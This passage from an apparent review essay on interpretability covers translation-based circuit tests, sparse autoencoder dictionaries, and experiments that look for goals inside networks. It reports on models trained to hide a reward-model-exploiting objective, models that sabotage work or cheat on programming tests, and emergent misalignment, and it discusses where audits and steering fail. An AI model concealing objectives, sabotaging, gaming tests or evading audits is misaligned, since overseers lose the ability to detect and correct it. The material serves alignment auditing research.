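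Because the activations still identify the input exactly, a complicated enough translation can recover the input, compute the algorithm's answer, and set the activations so that the later layers output that answer. The network then passes the test even though the translation computed the answer.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used the same task as the earlier example of John, Mary and the milk. Their proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible translation, it matched untrained Pythia language models perfectly, although their weights were still random and they couldn't do the task. It could also be fitted to the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. (The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, so these experiments go beyond it.)

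Linear translations gave more sensible results. In the largest model tested, they came close to a perfect match only after training, and their success roughly tracked the model's performance. But allowing only linear translations assumes something about how networks store information, which is part of what researchers want to find out. If a network represents lengths along a curve, for instance, a linear translation may miss how it uses them. Yet without the restriction, the test is almost uninformative. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

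### Dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers who train sparse autoencoders don't propose an algorithm beforehand, but they choose how many features the dictionary can contain. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether a large enough dictionary would converge on a single, complete list of features that couldn't be divided further. They compared eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and two for a newer model, Gemma 2 2B.

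"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" shows that small dictionaries are incomplete by moving entries into them from larger ones. If an entry improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction of the activations, it had supplied something missing, and if it made the reconstruction worse, it duplicated what was already there. The dictionary with 1,536 entries had 657 that weren't close to anything in the dictionary with 768, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

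Larger dictionaries have the opposite problem, because they combine features that a smaller dictionary keeps apart. Suppose a network represents "blue" and "square" as perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. If a dictionary uses separate entries for them, the sparsity penalty for a blue square is $2\lambda$. If it has a "blue square" entry, it needs only that one, at strength $\sqrt{2}$, and the penalty is about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours the combined entry, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

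Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 entries of a dictionary. It broke the entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. These parts resembled the entries of ordinary dictionaries about the same size as the second autoencoder. The decomposition explained only 55% of the variance in the original entries.

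This is less worrying than the XOR result. Researchers can often work out how the entries of one dictionary relate to those of another, so the dictionaries differ in their level of detail more than they contradict each other. But nobody can tell from the network which level of detail is right. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose whichever suits the task. A researcher looking for goals might therefore find a single entry for deceiving users in one dictionary and find it spread over several entries in another.

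### Simple translations and new inputs

Allowing only simple translations partly answers the theorem about unrestricted ones. It rules out translations that contain the whole algorithm, but a linear translation can still make two unrelated parts of a network appear connected. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Parasite Features* with a rule that English speakers don't follow, in which the verb is singular if the subject is a man and plural if the subject is a woman.

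A numerical example shows how the false connection arises. Let $g$ be $-1$ for a male subject and $1$ for a female one, and suppose no later layer uses $g$. Let $n$ be $-1$ if the network is about to write a singular verb and $1$ if a plural one. "The man" then gives $(g,n)=(-1,-1)$, and "the woman" gives $(1,-1)$.

The translation from $(g,n)$ to $(g,\,n-g)$ is linear and reversible. It gives $(-1,0)$ for the man and $(1,-2)$ for the woman. If an experimenter replaces the man's first value with the woman's, the result is $(1,0)$. This translates back to $g=1$ and $n=1$, so the network writes a plural verb. The translation alone makes it look as if the network uses gender to choose the verb.

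Sutter and colleagues found translations of this kind in a Pythia model, and a more plausible case in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a 1, while adding 18 and 11 doesn't. If the model stores the carry separately, replacing the 1 from 27 + 64 with the 0 from 18 + 11 should change the first answer from 91 to 81. A translation slightly more flexible than the usual kind could produce such changes. Yet removing the two dimensions it used lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other parts of the model may have compensated, but the model probably didn't normally use the supposed carry.

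This objection applies less to the earlier swaps of "spider" for "ant" inside Claude. Gurnee and colleagues derived the directions for those swaps from the model's general tendency to say each word, rather than fitting them to produce the right answers about legs.

Another reply is to require a translation to work on new inputs, which catches some of the worst cases. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested their flexible translations on names they had not used in fitting, the translations failed. But the translations for untrained models did work on new sentences with familiar names, so the result depends on how the new inputs differ from the old ones. The false link between gender and verbs also worked on held-out sentences. Exposing it requires other evidence, such as whether the network still works without the part in question.

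Even with both requirements, the network that copies $a$, $b$ and $c$ still fits two descriptions. The translations are linear and work on every input, and the network needs all the parts they use. Requiring simple translations that also work on new inputs therefore rules out many false descriptions, but it can leave more than one.

Proving that only one description remains can also take a lot of work. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) notes that a single example proves that some circuit with at most five components is sufficient, whereas proving that no smaller circuit is sufficient requires ruling out all the smaller ones. With 20 components to choose from, there are 6,195 sets of one to four.

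### Different circuits that do the same thing

Several circuits would be less of a problem if they all carried out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) with a copying task. After a sequence such as A B C D, the model is given A B C again and has to supply D. They sorted words and word-pieces into four bands by how often they occurred in the training data, and added a mixed set as a control. They then searched for circuits three times with each set in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

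The circuits had different connections, and those for rare words were larger, but the models did not seem to copy rare and common words by different mechanisms. Connections found with one set of words also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the sets achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance by themselves. Swapping internal states between rare and common words also worked. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search method picks one of many interchangeable circuits, partly by chance.

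A method that never found different mechanisms would lead to the same conclusion, so they also trained small networks to copy under one cue and answer from memory under another. A separate test confirmed that the two rules relied on different components in six of these networks, and their method found the difference in all six.

This is the best recent answer to Méloux and colleagues, but it is only partial. It shows that circuits with different connections can count as the same mechanism when researchers describe them more coarsely, but not that the mechanism has only one correct interpretation. The researchers also did not examine features inside components. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) takes a similar approach, accepting that translations aren't unique and comparing circuits through their representations instead.

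### One explanation or several

Some people think there must still be one correct explanation. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a network's internal computation is already an implicit explanation of its behaviour, which researchers try to extract. They consider an explanation faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the network's activations, so producing the right outputs through different intermediate values isn't enough.

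This demand is sensible, but meeting it still requires a choice of translation. "The network forms $a+b$" doesn't mention any activations, so someone has to decide which activations count as $a+b$ before checking whether they match. An explanation that reproduced every activation exactly would require no such decision, but it would be as hard to understand as the network.

Williams and colleagues reject the search for one correct way to divide a network. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without asking which level is correct. The best division of a network may likewise depend on whether the goal is to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. They would judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. Méloux and colleagues mention a comparable case in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of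 mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) supports this position up to a point. Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. One of his examples is a picture of black and white bars made of 900 dots, with some dots the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, it is shorter to state the rule for the bars and list the exceptions, which take about 10 bits each, or 90 bits for all nine. If the colours are completely random, no rule shortens the description, so there is no pattern.

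Two people can find different patterns in the same data. One may prefer a simple rule with many exceptions, and the other a more complicated rule with fewer. Dennett thought both patterns could be real. He applied this to beliefs, and thought two ways of attributing them to someone could lead to different predictions without any deeper fact making one of them correct.

This fits the dictionaries well, since a small one gives a short description with larger errors and a large one gives a longer description with smaller errors. It also suggests a reason to reject unrestricted translations. A translation is part of the description, so if it has to contain the whole algorithm and a way of recognising every input, the description is no longer short. Researchers have already tried penalising probes for their length, although Sutter, Minder and colleagues note that the debate over how complex a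 probe should be was never resolved.

Dennett's tolerance of exceptions is harder to accept in a search for goals. "This assistant helps its users" could be a real pattern even if it fails in 1% of conversations, but in those conversations the assistant might be sabotaging their work, so someone looking for a hidden goal can't treat them as noise.

Having several descriptions is harmless if they make the same predictions in the cases that matter. The two accounts of the network that copies $a$, $b$ and $c$ always give the same total, so nobody needs to choose between them to predict what it will do. If two descriptions of an assistant differ on whether it would sabotage a user's work under certain conditions, at most one of them can be right, and researchers have to test the assistant under those conditions. Similarly, the experimenter has to use $(4,5,9)$ rather than $(4,5,6)$ to distinguish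 $a+b$ from $b+c$.

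## What experiments on goals inside networks show

Several research teams have looked for goals in networks whose goals they already knew, often because they had put them there. This lets them check their answers, which nobody can do for an ordinary commercial model. Some experiments also compare the evidence from inside the network with what an investigator could have learned from its behaviour.

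### Cheese or corner

Langosco and colleagues, who trained the coin agent, also trained agents to steer a mouse through mazes to some cheese. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of these agents. In its training mazes, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. In mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes went to the top-right corner instead.

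Mini and colleagues first studied the mouse's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate, so the mouse has to choose. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model that used only three distances predicted the choice correctly 82.4% of the time. For a given number of steps to the cheese, the mouse was more likely to go to it when it was closer in a straight line, such as just behind a wall.

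About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids called channels, each laid out roughly like the maze. Mini and colleagues then inspected pictures of these channels and found eleven that tracked the cheese's position. They replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the choice point in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but also in 11% of cases when it was in the same place, so the channels also carry a little information about other things.

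Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the mouse towards the matching part of the maze. To measure this, the researchers took the probability $p_i$ of the right move at each of the $n$ steps on the direct path to a square, and calculated

$$s = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}.$$

In small mazes without cheese, the average score was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. These scores overstate how well the edits controlled the mouse. On a ten-step path, 0.647 means a 1.3% chance that the mouse makes all ten moves without a detour, and 0.695 means a 2.6% chance. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

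The eleven channels are features in the sense used earlier, and the researchers could use them to redirect the mouse, which they could not do with behavioural statistics. But the channels mainly show where the network represents the cheese. They don't explain why the mouse sometimes goes to the corner instead, though the three distances were more informative about this.

### Editing a plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a network. It is harder to know what to look for than with cheese, because plans aren't visible on the screen. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned by reinforcement, without a built-in component for predicting the results of its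 moves. It solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before moving, which suggests planning, but a large collection of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent might store a plan square by square. For each square, they asked whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction, and whether the agent would step onto it and from which side. They trained linear probes to read the answers from the 32 activations at that square in one layer. The probes did much better than similar probes given only the board, so their accuracy depended on computation the network had already done.

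Together, the answers usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and the agent sometimes abandoned blocked routes. When the researchers made it stand still for five steps, the decoded plan predicted its later moves better.

To test whether the agent used these plans, they built levels with a short solution, which the agent normally chose, and a longer one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and at the start of the long route they added a direction for entering it. For comparison, they did the same with random directions of similar size.

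| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way: plan directions | Random directions | Agent pushes a box the long way: plan directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions worked surprisingly often, and their success varied greatly between sets, so disruption may account for part of the effect. The box experiment in the last layer gives the clearest evidence, because disruption alone rarely worked there.

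The researchers counted an edit as successful only if the agent still solved the puzzle, so these edits changed its route but not its final aim, which was never in doubt. They found the agent's smaller goals along the way. Someone with a copy of the agent could learn its eventual route by letting it play, but would not see the routes it considered and dropped.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

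Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, planted a goal in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku and challenged four teams to discover it. The goal was to do whatever reward models rate highly, even if users wouldn't want it. Reward models are separate networks that imitate human ratings, and developers often use them to train chat models.

The researchers trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It began to exploit the other five too, along with new biases described in a prompt. A model that had only acquired 47 habits would not have done this. Marks and colleagues say that a model has an objective if it acts consistently with pursuing it in many settings, including new ones. They don't require the model to represent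 the objective. Their definition is close to that of goal-relevant structure.

They also trained the model to conceal its objective. The auditing teams knew nothing about it and had different means of investigating:

| Team | Access | How it found the biases | Hours with at least one person working | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | A feature for reward-model biases | 1.5 | 1.5 |
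| 2 | The same | Odd behaviour, then a series of features | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Leading prompts, then a keyword search of the data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find them | 14+ | 70+ |

Team 1's researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours and inspected the features that became active. One of them responded most strongly to the invented documents in the training data. Team 3 started the model's answers for it, with a phrase about what it should remember not to mention. The model's continuations kept referring to reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team words to search for. (A coincidence involving a made-up name led them to the documents slightly sooner.)

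All three successful teams thus found the same documents, about 450 among 4.5 million pieces of text. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that success relied heavily on access to the training data. Team 3's success supports this, because the team had the weights but never used them. But there were only four teams, and the one that failed consisted of people from outside Anthropic. The teams' times are also hard to compare, because Marks and colleagues had planned only one team with sparse autoencoders and split it in two after one member solved the problem in 90 minutes.

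The researchers later found that Team 1 might not have needed to look inside the model. They used a small separate network to search the training data for texts similar in meaning to the same sentence about concerning behaviours, and one of the invented documents came 20th in the results. The search didn't involve the audited model, so it could not have revealed anything that model had learned.

The features worked in some cases where the search failed. An auditor could find a relevant feature by starting from a conversation in which the model put chocolate in an unsuitable recipe, even though the model didn't mention AI or reward models. Marks and colleagues concluded that interpretability can in principle help with audits, but that they would need more blind tests to show that it does in practice. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues have since released a replication of the model for testing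 auditing methods (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

### Prompts against internal tools

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, from flattery to a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used a milder and a stronger method to train the models not to confess. An investigating agent, itself a language model, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

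| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many pieces of text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus many invitations to write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many answers already begun for the model | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The most successful tools used another language model to write many varied prompts. Internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents and given the milder secrecy training. They made almost no difference for models trained on conversations and given the same secrecy training, and they lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points after the stronger secrecy training.

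Some tools helped more in particular cases than they did on average. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI policy as a topic to ask about. It succeeded in 15 of 16 with two of the prompt-writing tools.

Good internal evidence didn't always lead to a good guess. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, still asked general questions about puzzles and code. Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of such clues.

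Tools that examine a model's internals can also appear useful when asking the model directly would have been enough. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to rule this out. The researchers trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions according to a hidden rule about ten listed facts. In one scenario, a model decides whether to violate a safety policy, and the rule might depend on whether anyone is keeping logs. Some models learned to explain their real rule, some learned to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanations. An auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

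Let $D$ be the ten decisions, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the output of an internal tool, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's decision about it. Zhong and colleagues proved that the tool can raise an ideal auditor's accuracy by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}.$$

The quantity $I$ measures how much the tool reveals about the decision to someone who already knows everything else. If a truthful explanation has already stated the whole rule, $I$ is zero.

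When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal method. When they gave no explanation or a false one, methods based on gradients improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. A gradient measures how much the output would change if part of the input changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues' analysis suggests that gradients track which facts affect the decision, while the other methods mostly reflect which facts appear in the input.

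However, the ten cases were chosen at random. An auditor who could choose the cases might change one fact at a time, as the experimenters did when they moved the coin, and learn much the same thing as from a gradient. *Pando* shows that gradients can add information to a fixed record of behaviour, but not that they are more informative than a well-designed behavioural test.

In an experiment at Anthropic, behaviour alone was enough to identify models trained to sabotage the company's work. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three such models and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor who read its reports and the most suspicious conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's own summaries exposed only one saboteur,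 because it averaged over thousands of conversations and lost the clear evidence in single ones. The saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing, so they were easier to detect than the hidden objective.

### Planted goals and learned ones

All these audits used models in which somebody had deliberately installed the behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether tools that help in such cases would also help with behaviour that arises naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues give reason to doubt that they would, since training on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of a network's representations, which may make that behaviour easier to find than a goal that developed gradually from many kinds of data.

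The bias can also go the other way. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) tested 80 of the *Pando* models and found that the original training had damaged some of their other abilities. It then planted the same rules again with a gentler method, which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another. The retrained models were better at ordinary conversation, and their written reasoning was harder to tell apart from that of the model they started from.

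The next experiment used the logit lens, which decodes activations in the middle of a network into words as if they came from the final layer. The lens tended to improve most at recovering a model's rules when retraining had most improved that model's general abilities. In another set of 19 models, it worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). These are correlations, but they suggest that some of the poor results for internal tools reflect damage to the test models. However, planting behaviour with invented documents left recognisable traces in the activations, which could make other tools look better than they are.

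The Sokoban agent avoids this problem because it learned to plan without being trained to. But Bush and colleagues had to guess how it might represent a plan, and they could base good guesses on the rules of the game. It is much harder to guess how a language model might represent a goal that nobody has thought of.

### Narrow training, broad change

The best-known example of an unplanned shift in a language model is emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions. Their later account of the work, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, appeared in *Nature* in January 2026.

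Betley and colleagues discovered the shift by asking the model questions, and narrowed down its cause by changing the training data. They kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users wanted it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Training on these examples did not have the same effect. The code alone therefore could not explain the shift, which depended on what the code implied about the assistant who wrote it.

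In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI looked for the corresponding change inside the model. They used sparse autoencoders to compare the model before and after the narrow training, and found several features that they associated with misaligned characters. Strengthening or weakening the most influential one, which they called a toxic persona feature, could make misaligned answers more or less common. The feature could also help predict which models would become misaligned. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour.

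*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues, starts from a description of a trait, such as sycophancy or evil. An automated procedure prompts the model to show the trait or avoid it, and takes the difference between the average activations in the two cases as the trait's direction, much as Zou and colleagues did for utility. Chen and colleagues found that shifts in the model's activations along this direction during further training were strongly correlated with how much the model showed the trait afterwards. They could also use the direction to flag training examples likely to cause the change, whereas a behavioural test can only detect the change once it has happened. But researchers have to name the trait first, so the method is better for monitoring a known danger than for discovering an unknown one.

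### Is a character a level?

A language model can write in the voice of many characters, including the helpful assistant. These experiments suggest that the character might be a useful intermediate level of description. It is coarser than a feature, since a character involves many kinds of behaviour, but narrower than the goals of the whole network, since one network can play many characters.

The character also explains why different behaviours change together. If training on insecure code makes the assistant a malicious character, it should also give hostile answers on other subjects, and an innocent reason for the code should prevent them. Neither prediction follows from the general aim of predicting text. This is the kind of generalisation McClamrock wanted from a higher level of description.

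Marks and colleagues reasoned that the hidden-objective model's secrecy training had applied only to the assistant, so other characters might reveal what the assistant concealed. When they let the model write the user's side of a conversation as well, the simulated user revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of conversations, and the assistant in 0.2%. When the model continued ordinary text about an assistant, it revealed such information 11.4% of the time. The other characters seem to draw on the network's knowledge without having the assistant's objective.

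The network may also contain an internal trace of the assistant. In 100 ordinary conversations, Marks and colleagues found 83 features that were active more than 90% of the time on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Two of them concerned reward-model biases. The researchers thought of this test only after noticing one of the features, so they treat the idea that the marker stores the assistant's character as a hypothesis.

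The main objection is that a character is still described in terms of goals, beliefs and traits. Calling the assistant malicious describes the network's behavior at the agent level, much as Dennett's smaller and less clever homunculi are still described as agents, but doesn't explain how the network produces malicious answers. It also brings back the original problem, because a helpful character and one that pretends to be helpful can behave identically in every test so far.

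This objection is right that a toxic character is not an intermediate description, although the toxic persona feature that supposedly represents it may be one. The idea of a character is still useful for finding goals because it suggests behavioural tests, such as changing who is speaking or why someone asked for the code. Researchers can run these tests without settling where in the network the character is.

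### What each discovery required

| Study | What the discovery depended on | What behaviour alone achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | Features, for redirecting the mouse | Predicted the choice between cheese and corner in 82.4% of mazes |
| Sokoban | Features for each square, arranged like the board | Suggested planning but could not rule out rules of thumb |
| Hidden objective | Training data, which features or leading prompts helped to locate | Failed for the one team that had nothing else |
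| *AuditBench* | Mostly varied prompts, with features helping in some cases | Produced the highest success rates |
| Overt saboteurs | Test conversations and a human reader | Identified all five models |
| Emergent misalignment | Questions on unrelated subjects and altered training data | Revealed the change, though only after training |

None of these discoveries depended on the distances or shapes studied in representational geometry. The maze and Sokoban agents keep a map of the board in their activations, and persona vectors are directions in activation space, but the researchers looked for a particular property rather than comparing how the activations for many inputs are arranged. This may reflect the choice of experiments more than the value of geometry, since the auditors in *AuditBench* did not test geometric methods.

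The columns also measure different things. Predicting which way a mouse will go is different from changing its direction, and an auditor who finds a strange behaviour may still not know what it is for. Team 2 catalogued many of the hidden-objective model's strange behaviours before it found the documents that connected them.

### When steering misleads

Several of these studies treat a change in behaviour as evidence that they have found the direction the network uses. But steering along a direction can change the output even if the network doesn't normally use that direction. Suppose a network's activation has two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and its output is $x + 2y$. On every ordinary input $y$ is zero, so only $x$ affects the output. Adding 1 to $y$ still changes the output by 2, while adding 1 to $x$ changes it by 1. A researcher who judged directions by their steering effect would therefore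 choose $y$.

The direction $y$ fails the requirement in Beckmann and Queloz that the network must use a representation, because removing $y$ from ordinary runs changes nothing. Removing $x$ from those runs eliminates all the variation in the output. Mini and colleagues' swaps in the cheese channels also avoid the problem, since they used only values from other ordinary runs.

Steering real models can give equally puzzling results. Marks and colleagues found that strengthening some features for reward-model biases made the biased behaviour much less likely. In *AuditBench*, steering models towards honesty often made them admit to misalignment they didn't have, which led the investigator to pursue false leads.

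Mini and colleagues met a similar problem in the maze. They computed a cheese direction by subtracting the network's activations without cheese from its activations with cheese. Removing this direction made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding more of it had no effect. Removing it often had the same result as hiding the cheese from the network, so it may have changed what the network detected in the maze without changing its tendency to approach cheese.
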